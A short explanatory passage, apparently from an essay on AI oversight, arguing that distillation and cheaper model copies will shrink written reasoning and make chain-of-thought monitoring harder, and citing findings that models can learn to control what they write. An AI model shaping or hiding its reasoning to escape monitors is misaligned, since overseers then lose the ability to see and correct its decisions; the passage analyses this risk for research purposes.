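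Written reasoning is likely to shrink as copies become cheaper to run, which would make a large population of copies harder to monitor. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, and finds that training models on text written by other models can make them better at controlling what they write. Distillation uses such text to turn long reasoning into short answers. As long as human-level work requires long written reasoning, developers can run fewer copies and have more to read from each. Once later models can do the same work with little writing, developers can run many more copies but will see less of how each one reached its decisions.
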